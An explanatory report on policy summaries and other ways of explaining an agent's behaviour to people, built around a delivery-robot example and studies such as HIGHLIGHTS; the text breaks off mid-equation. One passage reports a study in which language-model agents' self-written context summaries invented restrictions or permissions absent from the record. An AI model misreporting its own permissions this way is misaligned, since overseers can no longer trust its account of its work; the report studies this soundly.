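# How to explain an agent's policy and objectives to people: policy summaries, important states and other forms of instruction

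## What a policy summary is and what it is for

A policy summary is a small set of examples of an artificial agent's behaviour, from which a person can predict what the agent will do in other situations. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a system that recommends medical treatment. It acts step by step, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Its policy is the rule that gives its action in each situation. Some researchers call a policy summary a "strategy summary".

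People need summaries because policies are too big to read. Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, built a simulated rescue robot that moves on a 10-by-10 grid with five landmarks, each of which may be present or absent. Even this simple task has 3,200 possible situations, and their simulated recycling robot has about 80,000. Watching the agent at work is a poor alternative to a summary. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, point out that much of what an agent does is dull (their example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour) and that viewers may give up or stop paying attention before anything important happens. They compare a summary to sports scouts' highlight videos, but say it should also show the agent's failures, which scouting videos tend to leave out.

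*Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) proposes policy summaries for people who must choose between agents that do the same job, work alongside an agent (as a surgeon does with a surgical robot), or decide how much an agent may do on its own. A driver who knows where a self-driving car performs badly can be ready to take the wheel there. These uses call for different summaries. Someone choosing between two robots wants to see the situations in which the robots behave differently, which may be rare in daily work.

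### States, actions and rewards

Such an agent is usually described as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. To illustrate each part, we can use a small robot that crosses a yard, cell by cell, to collect parcels and bring them to a drop-off point.

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment. For this robot, that means its position and whether it carries a parcel. The actions are moving up, down, left and right. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The robot's moves always succeed, so each chance is 1 or 0. The reward function encodes the agent's objective by assigning a number to each action in each state. Here all the numbers are penalties. Every move has a penalty of 1, entering a mud cell adds 3, and falling down the stairs adds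 20 and ends the run. A discount factor below 1 would make later penalties count for less than early ones. The delivery robot does not discount, so its objective is to deliver the parcel with the lowest total penalty.

A policy can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action in each state. It is Markovian if the choice of action depends only on the current state and not on how the agent got there. Whether a policy is Markovian depends partly on what the designer includes in the state. Suppose the delivery robot's state held only its position. In the same cell, the robot would sometimes head for the pick-up point and sometimes for the drop-off, depending on whether it had already collected the parcel, so an observer would need to know its history to predict its next move. If the state also records whether the robot has the parcel, the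 observer no longer needs that history.

Qian and Unhelkar consider only Markovian policies but assume nothing about where the policy came from or how good it is. An engineer may have written it by hand, or a planning or learning algorithm may have produced it. The delivery robot's policy is optimal, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

Another quantity used throughout the literature is the Q-value of an action in a state, which is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then follows its policy. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) explains that an agent with accurate Q-values can maximise its reward by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. If the loaded robot is beside the stairs, five moves from the drop-off, the step towards the drop-off has a Q-value of −5. The step onto the stairs has a Q-value of −21, made up of −1 for the move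 and −20 for the fall, which ends the run.

That is the first of four situations worth keeping in mind. The robot carries a parcel in all of them.

| Situation | What the options cost | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Beside the stairs, 5 moves from the drop-off | Walk on: 5. Step onto the stairs: 21 | Walks on |
| (b) Short detour: 4 moves through one mud cell, or 6 dry moves | Mud: 4 + 3 = 7. Dry: 6 | Takes the detour |
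| (c) Long detour: 4 moves through one mud cell, or 8 dry moves | Mud: 4 + 3 = 7. Dry: 8 | Goes through the mud |
| (d) Open floor, drop-off 3 moves straight ahead | Straight on: 3. One step the wrong way first: 1 + 4 = 5 | Goes straight on |

Cases (b) and (c) look much alike to a bystander, but the robot avoids the mud in one and walks into it in the other. In both cases, its choice is better than the alternative by a single point.

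### The task: better predictions on a budget

Qian and Unhelkar assume a user who knows the environment completely, meaning the states, the actions and their effects, but has only an estimate of the agent's policy. Write $\pi_R$ for the agent's policy and $\pi_U$ for the user's estimate of it. The user's knowledge is then the share of states in which the two agree:

$$K = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbb{1}\left[\pi_R(s) = \pi_U(s)\right]$$

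The term in the sum is 1 where the user predicts the right action and 0 where she does not, so $K$ runs from 0 to 1. A user who believes that the delivery robot always makes the fewest moves is right about (a), (c) and (d) and wrong about (b). If these were the only four states, her $K$ would be 3/4.

The task is to choose $k$ instructions that maximize $K$. An instruction is one unit of information about the agent, here a state and the action the agent takes in it. The budget $k$ represents the person's limited time and attention. In their experiment with human users, Qian and Unhelkar allowed 25 instructions per robot. For the rescue robot, this covers less than 1% of the states, and the user has to infer the rest.

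That inference makes the problem hard, because nobody can see into the user's head. Show situation (b) to the user who believes in the fewest moves. She may conclude that the robot counts mud as a cost and weighs it against distance. She may equally conclude that it never enters mud, in which case she now gets (b) right and (c) wrong, and her $K$ is still 3/4. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, therefore write the person's way of generalising into the problem:

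$$\max_{T:\,|T| = k} \; \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T, M),\, \pi^*\big)$$

Here $T$ is the summary and $M$ is a user model, which is an assumption about how people generalise from examples. $\hat{\pi}(T, M)$ is the policy that a person who fits $M$ would reconstruct from the summary. $\pi^*$ is the agent's true policy, and $\rho$ measures how similar the two policies are. $K$ is one possible choice of $\rho$.

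This measure is convenient because an experimenter can estimate it by showing people states and asking what the agent will do. Its weakness is that it counts all states equally. A user who errs only at the stairs also has a $K$ of 3/4, even though her mistake is more serious. Lage and colleagues also compared policies by the total reward they earn. On that measure, an error at the stairs loses 16 points and an error at (b) loses 1. The two measures can give different results. In one of their tests, on a simulator of HIV treatment, a reconstructed policy came close to the original in total reward although it predicted individual actions poorly.

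Accuracy figures also depend on which states are tested. Lage and colleagues scored predictions only on states outside the summary, so that nobody got credit for remembering an example. In a grid world, they also left states with several equally good actions out of the test for people, because a user could be marked wrong for naming an action as good as the agent's.

Amir and Amir vary the formula by using the budget for trajectories, which are short runs of consecutive states with the actions taken in them, reasoning that one second of a self-driving car reveals very little. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) also allows the reverse problem, in which the designer fixes a guarantee, such as coverage of the state space, and looks for the smallest summary that meets it.

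### Who picks the examples, and how

Qian and Unhelkar borrow the distinction between direct and indirect instruction from research on teaching. In direct instruction, the system picks what the user sees, as a teacher does in a traditional classroom. In indirect instruction, the user asks questions and the system answers them. The user might ask what the agent does in a state she has set up herself, or in which states the agent performs a certain action.

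In one account, methods of direct instruction differ in three design choices. One is the type of instruction, such as single examples or explanations in words. Another is the criterion, which measures how informative an instruction is. Some criteria depend only on the agent and its task, so every user gets the same summary. Tailoring a summary to a user requires a criterion that depends on what that user already believes.

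The remaining choice is which algorithm to use to search for the best set under that criterion. The delivery robot shows why this matters. Suppose again that the user believes the robot takes the fewest moves and, on seeing (b), will conclude that it never enters mud. Showing (b) alone gains nothing, as the arithmetic above showed, and neither does showing (c) alone, because she already predicts it correctly. Together they can take her to a $K$ of 1, since only a robot that weighs mud against distance fits both. A greedy algorithm adds one example at a time, always the one with the largest immediate gain, so nothing leads it to start with either. An algorithm that looks several instructions ahead can find the pair.

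In indirect instruction, the system has to answer the user's questions well rather than select examples for her. She can ask about whatever puzzles her, but only if she is aware of what she doesn't know. Someone who is sure that the robot takes the shortest route has little reason to ask about mud. Amir and colleagues add in their 2018 and 2019 papers that tools for querying a policy require a lot of knowledge and effort from the user. Direct instruction spares her that effort, but the system has to guess what she misunderstands. Qian and Unhelkar's AI Teacher system combines direct and indirect instruction.

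### The whole policy in advance, or one decision afterwards

Most earlier work on explaining agents dealt with single decisions after the fact. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne call this *ex post* explanation and contrast it with summaries, which describe the agent's behavior *ex ante*, before it acts. In their medical example, an explanation gives the agent's reasons for prescribing a particular drug to a particular patient. A summary shows several patients in different conditions and the treatment the agent would assign to each.

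A good explanation of one decision can still leave a person unable to predict the next. Someone who sees the delivery robot wade through the mud in situation (c) may ask why, and "because that way was shorter" is a true answer. But if they apply that reason to situation (b), they will make the wrong prediction. Amir and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of explanation by attaching reasons for individual decisions to the examples in a policy summary.

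*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers, from a literature search that ends in 2024, by whether they explain a policy, a particular sequence of steps or a single action. (Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial, error and reward.) The survey counts 29 works on policy summaries, a fairly small branch of the field, and 88 that instead put the policy itself into a form people can read, such as a decision tree or a set of rules. Summaries are attractive because they show people the agent's behaviour, so even an opaque agent can be left unchanged.

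### From teaching agents to informing people

The first tools for choosing examples came from research on how one agent can teach another. Torrey and Taylor had a trained agent watch a novice agent practise, and the teacher could tell the novice the right action only a fixed number of times. They set this limit mainly because they hoped to teach humans eventually, and human students would have limited patience. To make the best use of its advice, the teacher could save it for important states, those with a large gap between the highest and the lowest Q-value. Torrey and Taylor took this measure from earlier work by Clouse, who had used it to approximate a learner's confidence. In their experiments with a simulated car on a hill and with the arcade game Pac-Man, the same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it.

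A year later, Zhan, Fachantidis and colleagues (2014), in *Agents Teaching Humans in Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, adapted the teaching algorithms to people playing Pac-Man and reported that the algorithms improved human learning. Qian and Unhelkar cite this paper for the importance score, but the score is older. Ofra Amir also came to summaries from this line of research. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, objected that existing methods required the teacher to monitor the student constantly, which is a burden if the teacher is human. Two years later, Amir and Amir used the importance score to pick the scenes for HIGHLIGHTS, their summary algorithm.

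Policy summaries use the same score as teaching, but for a different goal. A student of Pac-Man has to play well, whereas the reader of a summary has to predict what the agent will do, including its mistakes. A teacher has no reason to demonstrate its own mistakes, but they may be the most useful thing for a supervisor to see. So the score's success in teaching is only weak evidence that it makes good summaries, and Amir and Amir had to test that separately.

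The 2018 and 2019 papers by Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne then set out a three-part framework for the whole problem. Both are position papers, and they offer much of the framework as conjecture. One component, state extraction, selects the situations to show. The 2018 paper proposes two ways to do this. The designer can use the agent's own calculations, such as its Q-values, or draw on human judgement by having people program their own strategies into a bare agent and looking for situations where the programs diverge. The 2019 paper adds a third way, which is to choose the examples from which a learning algorithm best reconstructs the policy, in the hope that they also help people.

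The interface presents the result, perhaps as video clips for a physical robot and as charts or text for an investment program, and lets the user focus on what she cares about. State representation translates the agent's description of the world into one a person can follow. An agent that trades stocks may combine prices, short-term and long-term trends and political events in a way that no user would. For a search-and-rescue robot, the 2019 paper suggests that experts could help reduce raw sensor readings to a map and the likelihood of collapse in each area. This would also leave far fewer states to choose from.

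## Describing the agent's states and collecting candidate examples

To show a user what an agent does in a state, someone must first decide which facts describe a state. The delivery robot's state, for example, must record whether it has the parcel. Nobody knows in advance which facts to include for an unfamiliar agent, but recordings of the agent at work can reveal what is missing.

### Checking that the description fits

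Suppose the delivery robot works in a yard of 10 by 10 cells, with the pick-up point on the left and the drop-off on the right. It crosses one cell in the middle on every trip. A designer who describes states by position alone records 40 crossings of that cell and finds that the robot went left 20 times and right 20 times. The question "what does the robot do here?" then has no correct answer, and even a user who had memorised the whole recording could predict only half of these moves. Adding the parcel to the description removes the conflict:

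| Description of the state | Crossings | Went left | Went right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle cell | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Middle cell, not carrying | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Middle cell, carrying | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In general, a description is sufficient if the past adds nothing to it:

$$\Pr(a \mid s, h) = \Pr(a \mid s)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $s$ is the state as the designer describes it, and $h$ is anything that happened earlier. To test this, the designer groups the recorded steps by state, finds the states where the agent took more than one action, and looks for an earlier event that separates those actions. For the delivery robot, that event is the visit to the pick-up point. The designer then adds to the state description the least information needed to record the event. The robot's complete route would also separate left from right, but a "carrying" flag is enough and only doubles the number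 of states, from 100 to 200.

The test can miss problems in two ways. A state that the robot visited only once cannot show a conflict, so rarely visited states pass by default. A description that includes the step number or the complete route also passes, because it makes nearly every state unique, but the user can't generalise from it, since the states she sees will rarely come up again. The designer therefore wants the shortest description that passes on plenty of data.

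The rescue robot built by Qian and Unhelkar is a published example of such flags. Its five landmarks are a fire, debris, a patient, a hospital and a pond, and a yes/no feature for each of them turns 100 positions into 100 × 2⁵ = 3,200 states. The robot puts out the fire first, then clears the debris, picks up the patient and visits the hospital, and it keeps out of the pond. From the same cell it may therefore head for the fire if there is one and for the debris if there isn't. Their navigation robot needs a different addition. It moves by turning and driving, so its state includes the direction it faces, for a total of 400 states. (Fewer states did not make it easier to understand: many participants found it the hardest of the three robots, perhaps because it sometimes drives backwards.)

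### Random choices, hidden facts and changing policies

Sometimes no earlier event explains why an agent takes different actions in the same state, because it chooses at random. Such a policy can still be Markovian, as long as the probabilities depend only on the current state. For example, the delivery robot might take the short detour around the mud 70% of the time and walk through the mud otherwise. A single example would have a 30% chance of showing the less common choice, and the user might take it for a rule. Five runs from the same state would show both choices about 83% of the time, but giving the percentages is simpler. The test of the user's knowledge also has to change, since nobody can predict this robot's individual choices correctly more than 70% of the time in the long run. It is fairer to ask the user how often the robot takes the detour.

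Users may not expect an agent to act at random. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) noticed that participants brought preconceptions to the task, such as assuming that a policy is deterministic. The observation was anecdotal, but it is a reason to tell users when an agent acts at random.

Qian and Unhelkar assume that the agent can see the whole state, but many agents can see only part of it. Suppose the delivery robot's camera reaches only two cells ahead. The robot enters a passage, finds mud at the far end, comes back and goes another way. A bystander who could see the mud from the start would think entering the passage was a mistake. The state description should therefore include what the robot can observe, and the interface should show the user that limited view as well as a map of the yard.

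Even that is not enough if the robot has a memory. At the entrance to the passage, its camera shows the same picture before and after the failed attempt, yet the robot goes in the first time and walks past the second time. The description therefore fails the test for a Markovian description, and we can fix it by adding another flag, "has found mud in this passage". But each flag doubles the number of states, so ten flags for ten passages would multiply it by 1,024.

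In many learned agents, the memory has no such convenient name. Saulières lists recurrent neural networks among the common designs for partially observable tasks; these networks carry internal numbers from one step to the next. A designer can look for readable facts that stand in for those numbers, or try to simplify the network itself. *Know your Trajectory* (F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Danesh and colleagues on replacing a recurrent policy with a finite automaton, which has a limited set of memory states and moves between them.

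A policy that is still learning can also fail the test because its choices change between versions. Say the designers retrain the delivery robot so that mud adds 5 penalty points instead of 3. In the long-detour case, the muddy route now incurs 4 + 5 = 9 points and the dry one still incurs 8, so the robot switches to the dry route. A recording that spans the update contains both choices in the same state, and only the policy version explains the difference. A summary should therefore describe one fixed version and name it. After each update, the designer can rerun the agent in every state the summary contains, which takes little work with a budget of 25 examples, and should show returning users the examples in which the action has changed.

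### Where the examples come from

Once the description is settled, the designer needs a pool of candidates to select from. Recorded runs are the easiest source. They contain only situations that really occur, along with what led up to them. But common situations fill most of a recording, so the delivery robot's would mostly show open floor.

This problem is worse when the agent is well trained. F and colleagues worked with two simulated tasks, swinging up a jointed arm and landing a spacecraft, and collected runs throughout training so that the pool held good and bad attempts. When they used only runs from a fully trained agent, most were nearly identical in quality and gave less insight. Runs from early training provide contrast, and a designer can use them to show what the agent has learned to avoid. But an earlier policy produced them, so they would be misleading as examples of what the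 agent does now.

The alternative is to treat every possible state as a candidate, as Qian and Unhelkar do. The designer looks up the policy's action in each one, so rare states are as easy to find as common ones. This works for 3,200 states or even 80,000, but not when the states are camera images. The list may also include states that never arise. If the delivery robot picks up the parcel automatically on entering the pick-up cell, it is never in that cell without a parcel, and an example of that state would waste part of the budget.

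How much a recording misses is easy to estimate. Suppose a situation occurs in 1 state per 1,000, and treat the steps as independent. The probability that it appears at least once in a recording of 500 steps is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.39$$

So the recording will probably miss the situation. To have a 95% chance of capturing it, the designer would need to record about 3,000 steps.

The real figure is often worse because consecutive steps are not independent. If the rare situation is a blocked gate that holds the robot up for ten steps each time, the gate is blocked only about once in 10,000 steps, and the probability that a 500-step recording includes a blockage falls to roughly 5%. Many short recordings from different days would cover more situations than a single long recording of the same total length.

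Designers usually want to catch many rare events, not just one. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, derive a bound for this case. Let $r$ be the number of different transitions (one kind of step following another), and suppose each appears in a run with a probability of at least $p$. To see all of them with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to record

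$$N \geq \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent runs. For a programming agent with 51 transitions, $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this gives about 693 runs. Cho and colleagues found that dependence between runs raised the number needed by about 11% on average. But if the agent never reaches a situation under its usual conditions, $p$ is zero and no amount of recording will help.

### Showing what the agent does in unfamiliar places

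Frost and colleagues wanted to prepare users for those situations. An agent that always starts in the same room may take almost the same path every time, so none of its recorded runs show what it would do elsewhere. The researchers let the agent run and paused it at a random point. A second policy, built for exploration, then steered it somewhere new for a fixed number of steps. They steered the agent there because an arbitrarily chosen state might be impossible to reach. The original policy then took over again, and users watched what it did. Frost and colleagues call the new starting points counterfactual states because the videos show what the agent would do if it found itself there.

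When they don't know where the agent will work, they try to spread these starting points evenly over the states it can reach. Someone who knows more can concentrate on the states the agent is likely to encounter. For the delivery robot, these might be states on the far side of the yard, where a new pick-up point is due to open.

They tested the idea with workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The agent moved through four connected rooms and had learned to reach a goal starting from one of them. Each participant watched ten videos. One group saw randomly chosen runs that started in that room. Another saw runs, also from that room, that contained "critical states", defined here as the states where the agent's choice of action was least random. The third saw counterfactual runs.

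Participants then answered ten questions on one of two tasks. In the behaviour task, the agent started in a room where it usually failed, and participants picked which of three videos showed what it actually did next. In the performance task, they predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given starting point.

| Videos shown | Correct continuation (guessing: 33%) | Correct prediction of success or failure |
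|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63% |
| Runs with critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual runs | 36% | 69% |

The counterfactual group did significantly better on the behaviour task, but only because the other groups did so badly. Its own score was barely above guessing. The 4% score is more interesting. One of the two wrong answers showed an agent that always reached the goal, and people who had watched ten runs from a room where the agent did well probably expected it to succeed everywhere. Frost and colleagues list that assumption among the preconceptions they noticed. If so, the ordinary summary misled people, who would have scored higher by guessing without watching any videos.

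The groups did not differ significantly on the performance task. Each of the task's two policies could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions were spread evenly over the rooms, a participant who always answered "fail" would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any group was.

The study was also small, with 10 people per group on the behaviour task and 17 to 21 on the performance task. Its conditions favoured the method, because Frost and colleagues programmed the exploration policy by hand so that it could reach any cell. In a complex environment, the policy would have to learn to explore and might miss important states. Still, the experiment makes a good case for including unfamiliar states in the pool, even if ten randomly chosen videos are a poor way to teach people about them.

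The approach also has limits that no exploration policy can remove. Frost and colleagues expect it to help when the agent starts somewhere new but reachable, or when the environment changes in only a few places. They do not expect it to help if the agent starts somewhere it could never have reached in training, or if the effects of its actions change everywhere. For example, people who watched videos of the delivery robot on dry ground would learn little about how it would behave in a yard covered in ice.

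A designer who includes unusual states in a summary should label them. Otherwise, a user who sees the delivery robot get lost in three videos out of ten may conclude that it gets lost on 30% of its trips, even though somebody had to carry it to the places where it got lost.

### Language-model agents

All of this is harder with agents built on language models, which write code, search the web or operate software. Such an agent chooses its next step from its context, which is all the text the model receives: its instructions, the user's request and a record of the steps so far with their results. If the whole context counts as the state, the policy is Markovian almost by definition. But two runs soon have different contexts, so, as with the delivery robot's complete route, an example that pairs a context with an action would almost never apply again. A usable summary needs a shorter description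 of the state, which will leave out text that the next step may depend on.

Cho and colleagues described the agent's state very briefly. They reduced each message to a type of activity, such as a search or an edit, and used only the latest activity as the state. On twelve public datasets, this produced diagrams of 7 to 43 states, small enough for a person to look over. Knowing the latest activity removed between 51% and 68% of the uncertainty about the next one (measured as entropy). That is a lot for so little information, but it concerns only the type of step, not its content.

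In one of their examples, an agent searches, edits, searches again and then executes its code. Uncertainty remains because the state "search" leads to an edit the first time and to execution the second, just as the middle cell of the yard led both left and right. A single flag is unlikely to remove it here, because the next step may depend on what the search found and on what the user asked for many steps earlier.

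Language models predicted the next activity better with the diagram as context than with a rival method on all eight datasets in that comparison, and the difference was significant on six. Whether the diagrams would help people in the same way is an open question.

It is also unclear whether such a diagram describes the model or the harness, the software that supplies the model with tools and instructions. Cho and colleagues built one diagram from four models' runs on a set of customer-service tasks, and every step of each model's runs fitted it. They conclude that the harness shapes the pattern more than the model does. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), which analyses 345,667 runs from 21 benchmarks, seems to point the other way, as it reports stable traits that belong to the model after controlling for the task and the harness. Both can be true if the harness determines which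 steps can follow which, while the models differ in how often they take each path and in how they write. For someone summarising such an agent, the version of the agent therefore includes its harness as well as its model.

When an agent's context fills up during a long task, it may write a summary of its work and continue from that. The full record then no longer describes what the agent is acting on, so a description of its state needs to include the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tested small open models on artificial office and coding tasks and looked for summaries that contradicted the record about what the agent was allowed or required to do. Two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2–2.4% of the readable summaries and an invented permission in 0.1–1.3%. They read only summaries flagged by automatic rules, so these counts may omit some cases. The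 shares are small, but anyone using the full record to predict the next step of an agent with such a summary would be working from the wrong state.

### Reports on many runs, and what people can do with them

Since single states rarely recur, some researchers look for patterns across many runs. *Gym-Anything* (2026) used a language model to summarise each of 2,981 runs of software-using agents and identified 15 recurring patterns. In one, the agent abandons the graphical interface for other tools, such as the command line. This happened in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a difference that a user could not have learned from watching two or three runs.

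Such figures depend on how well a language model reads the runs. *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool for analysing long runs, warns that these models can overstate their confidence and that human reviewers may read too much into the results.

Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, try to guard against this by having some language-model agents propose patterns from a sample of runs and others test each proposal against all the runs. The final report gives the frequency of each confirmed pattern and cites runs in which it occurs. One finding was that 94 of 112 wrong answers that involved Python came from code that ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model.

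In another test, human experts used the reports to improve the software around an agent. Performance rose by 30.4 percentage points over the unmodified version, compared with 16.2 points for experts who had reports from the best competing system. This is good evidence that the reports help developers, but weaker evidence that they help people predict an agent's behavior, because a developer can fix a fault without knowing what the agent will do in an unfamiliar case.

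Other user studies concern single runs. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight participants looked up facts about recorded runs, such as how the agent had spent its time. With the new interface, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and got 93% right instead of 80%. In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 14 researchers reviewed long research runs and reported that they understood the agent's decisions better with a branching diagram of what it had pursued and set aside. The first result measures how well people find information in a record and the second is the participants' own judgement of their understanding, so neither measures how well people can predict the agent's behaviour.

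*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this judgement can be badly wrong. The researchers studied a language model as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and produced short statements about how its behaviour changed during training. Some statements came from a language model that summarised the games in stages. Others came from applying a sparse autoencoder to a separate model that read the transcripts. A sparse autoencoder separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text.

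Three experts judged 90% of the statements from the summaries to be helpful, a higher share than for either kind of autoencoder statement. Then 32 other participants saw pairs of excerpts, one from early and one from late in training, and had to tell which was which, with and without one of 18 statements to guide them. Only one of the statements from the summaries improved their accuracy. It described a growing focus on opposing Germany and added 41 percentage points. Results for the autoencoder statements varied widely. One about dividing the map into spheres of influence added 52 points, while one about switching to foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points, partly because several of the excerpts contained no foreign language.

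Each statement received only about 15 of the 277 responses, so the individual figures are rough. The task also put the summaries at a disadvantage, because they described strategies that unfold over a whole game, while participants saw only short excerpts. A full game transcript is about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Yan and colleagues suspect that longer excerpts would have helped.

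## Types of instruction and how to choose among them

Once the designer has a pool of states, she still has to decide what to tell the user about them. She can show a state with the agent's action, play a whole run, give a rule, or simply state what the agent is trying to achieve. The delivery robot, which accepts a detour of two extra moves to avoid a mud cell but not one of four, shows how much these types of instruction differ. (Two routes between the same cells of a grid always differ by an even number of moves, so three never comes up.)

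| Type of instruction | The robot and the mud |
|---|---|
| Single example | The robot has a parcel and there is mud directly ahead. It steps to the side. |
| Trajectory | It steps to the side, walks four cells past the mud and steps back in line at the drop-off. |
| Important state | Beside the stairs, the robot walks on. (No mud situation qualifies.) |
| Key action | The robot steps to the side instead of into the mud, which saves it 1 point. |
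| Multi-example summary | Three examples: mud with a short detour, mud with a long detour, and the stairs. |
| Rule | If one mud cell is in the way, take the dry route if it is at most two moves longer. Otherwise go through. |
| Statement of the objective | Each move costs 1 point, each mud cell 3 more, and a fall down the stairs 20 more and ends the run. The robot keeps the total as low as it can. |
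| Answer to a question | The user asks when the robot enters mud. Answer: when the dry route is at least four moves longer. |

The single example is the least informative because it shows the user only a step sideways. The trajectory shows that the robot is going around the mud, but not that it would behave differently if the detour were longer. A summary of important states omits the mud because the robot's options there differ by only a point or two, compared with 16 at the stairs. By the same standard, the saving of 1 point is too small for the action to count as a real key action.

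The rule is enough for any situation with one mud cell, but it doesn't cover two in a row. With the objective, a person can work out that two mud cells add 6 penalty points, so the robot will accept a detour of four extra moves but not one of eight. A person can also work out from the objective, but not from the other instructions, that the robot could do better by falling down the stairs on purpose. A fall adds 21 penalty points in all and ends the run, so this happens when the rest of the trip would add more than 21. No dry trip across an open yard of 10 by 10 cells is that long, but one in a yard full of walls might be.

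The price of all this information is that the user has to do the sums. More generally, each type leaves her something different to work out and requires something different from the system:

| Type | What the user learns | What she must infer | What the system needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single example | The action in one state | The reason, and the action everywhere else | The policy and a way to display a state | Several explanations fit the example |
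| Trajectory | How successive actions fit together | Which steps mattered | Recorded runs or a simulator | Dull steps use up the budget |
| Important state | The action where a mistake is costly | What the danger is, and what happens in ordinary states | Q-values, or an estimate of them | The puzzling behaviour involves small differences |
| Key action | The choice, the alternative and what is at stake | Where else the same choice comes up | Q-values and a relevant alternative | The user had another alternative in mind |
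| Multi-example summary | A pattern across states | A rule or objective that fits all the examples | A way to select the set | The set omits a case, or she generalises differently |
| Rule | The action in a whole class of states | Whether a state belongs to the class | Named features and a method of finding rules | There are many exceptions or conditions |
| Statement of the objective | What the agent counts as good and bad, and by how much | The actions themselves | A known reward function with named features | Planning is hard, or the agent doesn't do what is best for its objective |
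| Answer to a question | What she asked about | What to ask | A way to query the policy | She is confidently wrong and doesn't ask |

The choice often depends on what the system needs to produce each type of instruction. An engineer who writes a policy by hand may never write down a reward function, and a neural network that reads camera images has no feature named "mud". Qian and Unhelkar chose single examples as their unit because these work in any domain. But they usually presented the examples as five-step trajectories, since a run is often easier to demonstrate than unconnected states. Each trajectory used five of the 25 instructions in the budget, so the system could show only five separate scenes.

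### Content and presentation

The type of an instruction is separate from its modality, which is the form in which it reaches the user. A sentence, a map with an arrow, an animation and a real robot in a yard can all convey that the robot steps around the mud. Some combinations of type and modality are awkward, though. The numbers in a reward function are easy to put into words but hard to act out, and demonstrating the fall down the stairs with a real robot could damage it.

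Most work on policy summaries uses simulated robots. *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans* (2024) added physical interaction with a robot to existing summary methods and concluded from experiments with people that combining virtual and physical training has particular advantages. This finding concerns the medium of training and does not settle which examples the robot should demonstrate.

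Experiments that compare explanations don't always separate content from modality. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) studied people working with an agent that explained itself through decision trees, counterfactual reasoning (what would have led to a different decision), natural language or comparable cases, or gave no explanation. It reports benefits from counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores. Natural language is a modality, but a comparable case is a kind of content that one could put into words or pictures. If one of these did better than the other, the wording, the content or both might be responsible.

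### "Policy summary", "important state" and "key action"

Qian and Unhelkar list policy summaries, important states and key actions as types of instruction, but a policy summary is a collection, and an important state is a single item that might go into one. "Important" describes how the designer picked the state. The user sees a state and an action in either case. In his survey, Saulières likewise describes a policy summary as a set of state-action sequences or critical states. He puts policies in the form of rules in a separate category, and notes that researchers have not agreed on how to classify explanations of this kind of agent.

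The meaning of "key action" is less clear. Qian and Unhelkar don't define it, and their citations don't settle it, because they cite seven works for all three terms together without matching works to terms. Those works cover quite different subjects, including teaching Pac-Man players (Zhan and colleagues), robots that communicate their objectives, minimal explanations of a decision, and strategy summaries that also mark what the agent attends to. The closest to a key action is probably in Sukkerd and colleagues' work on contrastive explanation, which compares the agent's choice with an alternative.

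One useful definition of a key action is an action that the designer singles out because choosing it over a particular alternative has large consequences. Defined this way, a key action identifies the alternative that matters, which an important state does not. Beside the stairs, only one of the robot's four possible steps is disastrous. A user who sees the robot walk on may not realise that the example is about the stairs, particularly if she assumes that the robot can climb them. The explanation "It walks on instead of stepping onto the stairs, which saves 16 points" makes this clear.

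### Naming an action or describing the reward

The choice between showing actions and stating the objective has a formal counterpart in research on how people teach agents. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of message, instructions and descriptions. "Instruction" has a narrower meaning there than it has had so far in this report, because it always names an action for the listener to take. It amounts to a partial policy, which fixes the action in some states and leaves the others open. A description gives information about the reward function.

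Their example is a guide who advises tourists on picking mushrooms. There are nine kinds, which combine three colours with three patterns, and the reward for picking mushroom $a$ is the sum of the values of its features:

$$R(a, w) = w^\top \phi(a)$$

Here $\phi(a)$ records which features the mushroom has, and $w$ contains the value of each feature. Every patch has three of the nine kinds, so there are 84 possible patches. The guide knows $w$ and sees the first patch, but can send the tourist only one message. If the message is "take the spotted red one", the tourist takes it in any patch that has it and picks at random in the others. If the message is "blue is worth −2", the tourist rules out every reward function inconsistent with it, averages over the rest and tends to pick the mushroom with the highest average reward.

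Suppose the tourist will visit $H$ patches. The guide rates a message $u$ by the average reward it leads to:

$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \left(1 - \frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

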